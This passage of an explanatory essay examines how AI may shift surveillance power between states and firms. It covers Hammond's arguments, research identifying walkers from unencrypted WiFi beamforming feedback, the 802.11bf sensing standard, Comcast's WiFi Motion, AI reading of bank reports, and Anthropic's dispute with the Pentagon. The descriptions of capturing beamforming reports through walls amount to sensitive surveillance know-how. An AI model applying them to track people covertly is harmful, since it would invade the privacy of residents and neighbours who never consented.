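Hammond then describes an opposing force, which is that constitutional rights bind governments much more than firms. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination lets a suspect refuse a lie detector test, but it does not bind a private employer. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act does stop employers from compelling such tests. Hammond expects it to become unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face is enough to detect lies. He also thinks firms will adopt AI much faster than governments, and concludes that liberal governments will probably weaken relative to the rest of society.

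By making monitoring cheaper, AI may increase what a government is able to do, while legal limits and slow adoption hold back what it does. A liberal state could therefore become more capable than it is today and still fall behind its largest firms, which also benefit from cheaper monitoring. China's government has fewer limits and would gain more. Hammond leaves open whether bureaucracies will grow. Regulators might write far more detailed rules, or automatic compliance might let agencies shrink.

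Almost any outcome would fit Hammond's argument. A larger surveillance state would confirm his point about monitoring costs, and a shrinking one would confirm his point about constitutional limits. He does not estimate how strong each force is, so he cannot predict which will happen.

His claim about slow adoption has some support. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried a program for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms flagged by the program did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings, and its response was slow and inconsistent. State capacity includes both gathering information and carrying out decisions, and the program improved only the first.

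The claim about constitutional limits has a larger gap because firms can pass what they learn to the police, as Sprint did when it sold them customers' locations. If the police can buy or demand a company's records, limits on their own sensors shift surveillance to private firms without weakening the state very much. Hammond's conclusion holds only where the law also restricts police access to those records.

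### The narrow corridor

Hammond sees AI as a threat to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain it. Despotism lies on one side of the corridor, and a state too weak to protect its citizens lies on the other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses their terms to classify China since 1949 as a despotic Leviathan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent one, and it places Britain and the United States inside the corridor. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralised but orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left the Taliban to provide order.

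The 2025 paper applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches at least the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could give governments far greater powers of surveillance and push societies towards despotism. It could also make private groups and individuals so capable that governments lose authority over them. Bullock and colleagues do not think free institutions sustain themselves. They point out that when industrial workers gained the power to organise on a large scale, democracies kept their balance by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. For AGI they recommend privacy-enhancing technology, human oversight of automated decisions and new forms of citizen participation.

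Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, published in 2023, forecasts what happens to the United States if its government changes little or not at all. By the early 2030s, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so companies turn to private arbitration. Later that decade, neighbourhoods buy drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras, which alert residents when they recognise a known burglar's gait. After 2040, many cities become private company towns. Their checkpoints scan vehicles for contraband and log each passenger's identity, and few people without private security venture outside. In his forecast, the country is a failed state by about 2045, apart from an "archipelago" of such places.

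Hammond calls this "informed speculation", and its many steps all depend on the government failing to adapt. His precedent is ride-sharing. He writes that taxis in New York went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, as private platforms with customer ratings displaced a public licensing system. This shows how quickly a private service can take over one regulated market, but it is much weaker evidence about courts or policing, where the state can use force and a private provider needs its permission. Hammond also assumes that people who dislike one enclave's rules can leave for another, which protects them little if every enclave demands the same surveillance. He returned to the subject in a podcast interview, Forethought's *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026). According to Forethought's summary, he discussed private alternatives to government functions and Estonia's digital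 government as a model.

Despite these dangers, Hammond opposes a pause in AI development and doubts that one is possible. He wants new oversight of the most powerful models, and he warns that releasing dangerous capabilities openly before defences are ready could hasten the AI Leviathan. A voluntary pause would probably be fragile because, as in the game with the glasses, each developer gains by continuing while the others stop. An enforced pause might be easier than a ban on the glasses, because inspectors would have to watch a limited number of large developers instead of the whole population. But it would do little about WiFi sensing, which university researchers can develop with cheap equipment.

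## Routers, homes and government records, 2025 to 2026

University researchers then showed that WiFi can reveal who is in a room as well as what they are doing. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recognised people by how they disturbed WiFi signals while walking past, even though they carried no device. The researchers used beamforming feedback information (BFI), a compressed report on the radio channel that many WiFi devices already send to the router.

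### Recognising a walker from BFI

A modern router has several antennas and can aim its signal at a particular laptop or phone. To do this, the router sends a known test signal. The device measures the signal's CSI (how each frequency weakened and shifted on the way), compresses the result into a set of angles and transmits them back. WiFi does not encrypt these reports, so an ordinary WiFi device within range can record them without the network's password.

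CSI is harder to obtain than BFI because most WiFi chips do not pass it on to other software. Todt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6% of WiFi devices in use let anyone extract CSI, whereas more than half already supported BFI in 2023. BFI also gives a listener more views of the room, one from each reporting device, because each report describes the path between that device and the router, wherever the listener is.

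The team recorded 197 people at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in November 2024. Their average age was 23. Each walked the same path 40 times at a normal pace and 20 times in each of four other ways: quickly, with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, and through a turnstile. Four devices, one of them in the neighbouring room, sent data to the router. Because of technical faults, the team had usable BFI for only 161 participants.

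After training on 80% of the normal walks, a neural network identified the walker in the rest with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for guessing. When it trained on only 20% of the walks, its accuracy still exceeded 90%. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the device in the next room. The network also reliably recognised people walking in the other four ways, which it had not trained on.

The network can identify only people it was trained on, and would label a stranger as one of the 161 participants. An observer must therefore first record the target when something else reveals their identity. Todt and colleagues suggest that the target's phone could reveal it. Someone who usually carries a phone but leaves it at home for a protest might then still be recognisable.

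In a public place, most passers-by would be people the system had no record of. If 1,000 people walked past a café and one of them was the target, a system that wrongly matched 1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. The 99.5% figure does not measure how often the network would make this mistake, and Todt and colleagues did not test for it.

The team also did not test recognition on a different day, in a different room or in different clothes. Each participant did all their walks in one visit of at most an hour, in one layout, and the instructions ruled out baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heeled shoes. The network might have learned to recognise the recording session instead of the person, for instance from a slow drift in the equipment. To check this, the team gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in. Even with two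 guesses, it linked these to a neighbouring participant only 2.3% of the time. This makes drift an unlikely explanation, but the test cannot show whether the network relied on shoes that someone wore for the whole visit.

Accuracy fell sharply when the viewpoint changed. It was below 5% when the network trained on reports from the most accurate device and was tested on reports from the others, and a little over 25% between two devices mounted one above the other. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that someone could recognise regular visitors to a café where the router and other devices stay in place, but following a person across a city would require new labelled recordings in each location. PerceptAlign addressed the same dependence on layout in pose estimation.

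The network was less accurate with CSI, at 82.4%, which surprised the researchers because devices compute BFI by compressing CSI and discarding detail. The compression may remove noise, but it did not protect anyone's identity. An older CSI method with more specialised processing did about as well as BFId, so the gap is probably partly due to the team's deliberately simple network.

### Pose from the same reports

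In November 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used BFI to recognise a person's activities with 90% accuracy (*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*). Their system, BeamLens, also located joints in three dimensions, with an average error of 8.6 cm, and drew silhouettes. The overlap between the estimated and true outlines was 71% of the total area the two covered.

BeamLens uses the reports to recover the direction in which each reflection left the router and how much later it arrived than the direct signal. One router has its antennas in a horizontal row and a second has them in a vertical row, which gives views of the body's width and height. Four antennas are normally evenly spaced, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the researchers moved them to 0, 1, 4 and 6. The distances between pairs then include every whole number from 1 to 6, so software can treat the four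 antennas approximately as a row of seven, which separates directions more finely.

The 8.6 cm error is similar to those of the better CSI systems in familiar rooms, although the systems were tested on different data. Zhang and colleagues also report that BeamLens works well with unfamiliar rooms and people. But it needs the rearranged antennas, a known position for each device, and a few seconds of recording in the empty room before each session. BFI is easier to get than CSI, and a neighbour can receive it through the wall. But the neighbour can't arrange any of these conditions, so whoever controls the room keeps most of the advantage in pose estimation.

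Less detailed information is easier for outsiders to obtain. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which eavesdroppers used BFI to tell through a wall whether a room was occupied, which would be enough information for a burglar. They also cite work that inferred passwords from keystrokes.

### The WiFi sensing standard

Until recently, each WiFi sensing system had its own way of getting measurements from devices built for communication. IEEE, the engineering association that writes the WiFi standards, has now made sensing an official function. Its *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks* page gives 26 September 2025 as the publication date of the sensing amendment, IEEE 802.11bf, which lets routers and other devices request sensing measurements from each other in a common format.

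The final version of the standard includes privacy protections, although Todt and colleagues complained before its publication that IEEE was planning it "without any privacy protections". *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (Tomasin, Volpato and Centenaro, 2026) lists two: devices can change the address that identifies them, and they can use secure session keys. These measures keep outsiders from exploiting sensing traffic but do not restrain the network's owner, whom Tomasin and colleagues hold responsible for any surveillance. The standard also does not specify where the owner may send the results.

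BFId used the feedback that ordinary WiFi traffic already produces, so it did not need the new standard. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described that feedback as unencrypted. On 23 October 2026 IEEE published another amendment, 802.11bi, titled Enhanced Privacy Protection (IEEE, 2025). An amendment helps only on equipment that implements it, and people keep routers for years.

Encryption and signal noise are forms of what Hammond calls physical adaptation. Neither is ready for households, so residents cannot yet buy the cheap shield that Hammond hopes for. Todt and colleagues found that making devices report less often barely reduced recognition. Adding noise slows the network, and existing prototypes require special radios. Encrypting the feedback would require a change to the standard that might leave older devices incompatible.

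European law provides part of his third response, regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and companies usually need a person's consent or another legal basis to process it. Tomasin and colleagues argue that the GDPR could apply even to sensing of people who carry no device. They worry more about mobile networks than about WiFi, because a single operator of a next-generation network may be able to offer sensing across a whole country. Their scheme also lets WiFi routers send data to the operator's system. Public authorities can process personal data without consent for purposes such as law enforcement, where national law permits it. A mobile operator could therefore acquire far more monitoring capacity than any police force has built, and have to share it with the police.

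### Comcast's WiFi Motion

The sensing that has reached homes on a large scale is much simpler. In August 2026 Comcast, a large American internet provider, launched a security package called Xfinity Shield, which includes WiFi Motion, a motion detector that works through the customer's router. Comcast first released WiFi Motion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*. It works on six router models, which 9to5Mac's *Comcast just turned millions of Xfinity routers into motion sensors* lists as the XB7, XB8, XB9, XB10, MXB1 and XER10.

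WiFi Motion is optional, although both headlines suggest that Comcast activated it in everyone's home. Comcast (2026) called it "an opt-in feature" in its launch announcement, and the company's *Xfinity Shield* page uses the same words. The early version was off by default, according to Comcast's support page. Customers had to turn it on in the app, accept the terms and choose which devices to use. The tens of millions of routers in the headline are therefore those that could detect motion, and far fewer households may use the feature.

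WiFi Motion detects movement from disturbances in the signal between the router and up to three stationary devices, such as a printer or a television. Each router-device pair covers a roughly oval area. The app shows which device sensed the movement but not exactly where it happened, and Comcast says customers can review seven days of events. Waving a hand may be enough to trigger detection at the highest sensitivity, while the lowest may require a larger movement, such as dancing.

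WiFi Motion, BeamLens and BFId perform three different tasks:

| Task | System | Result | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting motion | WiFi Motion | Something moved near a chosen device | A router and one to three stationary devices |
| Estimating pose | BeamLens | Joint positions, with an average error of 8.6 cm | Two links, rearranged antennas and a recording of the empty room |
| Identifying a person | BFId | Which of 161 known people walked past | Earlier labelled walks seen from the same viewpoint |

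Comcast states that WiFi Motion does not identify individuals, and the feature cannot reliably tell a person from a pet. Customers can exclude animals under about 40 pounds, but Comcast warns on its support page that the system may not distinguish them from children of that weight. Comcast does not guarantee that the feature will work, does not monitor the alerts and says that it is not a home security service. Furniture, building materials and the position of the router affect detection.

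These limits may not last. TechSpot quotes a Comcast executive, Kohposh Kuda, calling WiFi Motion "the foundation" for "more advanced use cases", and mentions services to help older people stay in their homes. The router already receives BFI from connected devices, so identifying people would require labelled examples but not necessarily a new sensor. The Xfinity app lets families group devices by person for parental controls, which could link a phone to its owner, the kind of label Todt and colleagues had in mind. Comcast has not announced any plan to identify people this way.

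The customer chooses to opt in, but the sensor covers everyone in the home. Xfinity's *Detect Movement in Your Home with WiFi Motion* suggests using WiFi Motion to check that children have come home from school on time. A controlling partner could use it in the same way. Comcast also recommends that people who share walls with neighbours lower the sensitivity, which implies that movement next door can set it off, even though the neighbours haven't agreed to be monitored.

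Comcast's terms also allow it to disclose information from WiFi Motion "to third parties without further notice to you" if the police are investigating a case, if the company is in a dispute, or if a subpoena or court order requires it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) commented in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* that the feature "sounds like a great surveillance tool". Even without names, a week of motion events shows roughly when people wake up, leave and return, and the customer's account links those events to an address.

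It is less clear how easily the police can get the log. Comcast's *Guidance for Law Enforcement* (2026) requires a valid legal request, except in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Investigators need a warrant for stored content such as home security video, but only a subpoena for basic account details. The guidance does not mention WiFi Motion, and a motion log doesn't closely resemble either category. Comcast usually provides stored records for free but charges $1,320 to set up a wiretap and run it for the first month. If a motion log counts as an ordinary stored record, the police would usually pay no fee for it and would have to do little more than the paperwork.

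If a court read the "general public use" condition in *Kyllo* literally, people could soon lose its protection against motion sensing through routers, but they would still be protected against identification from BFI, which remains a research technique.

WiFi Motion mostly illustrates a gradual change in norms, one of Hammond's three responses. It is close to what Hartzog and colleagues call a nick, because each household gets a free, useful feature that reveals only a little. Hammond's claim about private firms also partly fits, since Comcast now has a sensor in homes where the police would need a warrant to install one. But Comcast's gain does not weaken the state if investigators can ask the company for the results.

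### Reading the reports that banks already file

Governments can also learn more about people without new sensors, by reading records they already hold. The US Treasury's FinCEN adds about 4 million suspicious activity reports to its database each year, and officials read almost none of them. This gives the people in the reports some protection, which would shrink if the reports became cheaper to read.

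If a person needs ten minutes to read a report, reading a year's worth would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for about 320 people at 40 hours a week. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, this would cost $33 million. If a language model could read a report for a fifth of a cent, the same job would cost $8,000.

The federal government could afford to spend $33 million on reading the files once, but not easily for every question an official might think of. Officials might want one reading to find money laundering and another to find customers who had sent money to a particular country or charity. At $8,000 per reading, an agency could run hundreds of these searches, including many unrelated to the bank's original suspicion. Customers whose files had gone unread for lack of time would lose most of their practical obscurity.

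The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the reports, investigators would have 40,000 false leads. Spending an hour checking each one would cost $2 million, 250 times as much as having the model read the reports, so an agency might be tempted to skip the checks. Banks need only suspicion to file a report, so many of the people in the database have done nothing wrong.

None of Hammond's responses is readily available to these people. American law requires banks to file the reports and forbids them to tell the customer, who therefore cannot adapt to a particular report or object to it. The existing regulation creates the surveillance, and only a further rule on how officials may search the reports would restore some of the lost obscurity. The case also does not fit Hammond's expectation that monitoring capacity will shift from the state to firms. Private banks monitor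 their customers because the government ordered them to, and the government keeps the results.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can buy records as well as demand them, and in February 2026 such purchases became part of a public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates.

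Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's life and do so for huge numbers of people. Both sides could therefore consider mass surveillance unacceptable and still disagree about a program that analysed purchased data, because the Pentagon's test was whether the program was legal.

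After Anthropic held to its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

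The restriction resembles Hammond's third response, except that a company wrote the rule and tried to apply it to the government. The dispute supports his view that private firms now hold important monitoring capacity, since the Pentagon could afford the data but wanted an outside company's model to interpret it. The government's reaction also shows how limited a firm's control can be. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and later added language against domestic surveillance that covered purchased data. When several companies sell comparable models, one company's refusal hinders government monitoring only until another accepts the work.
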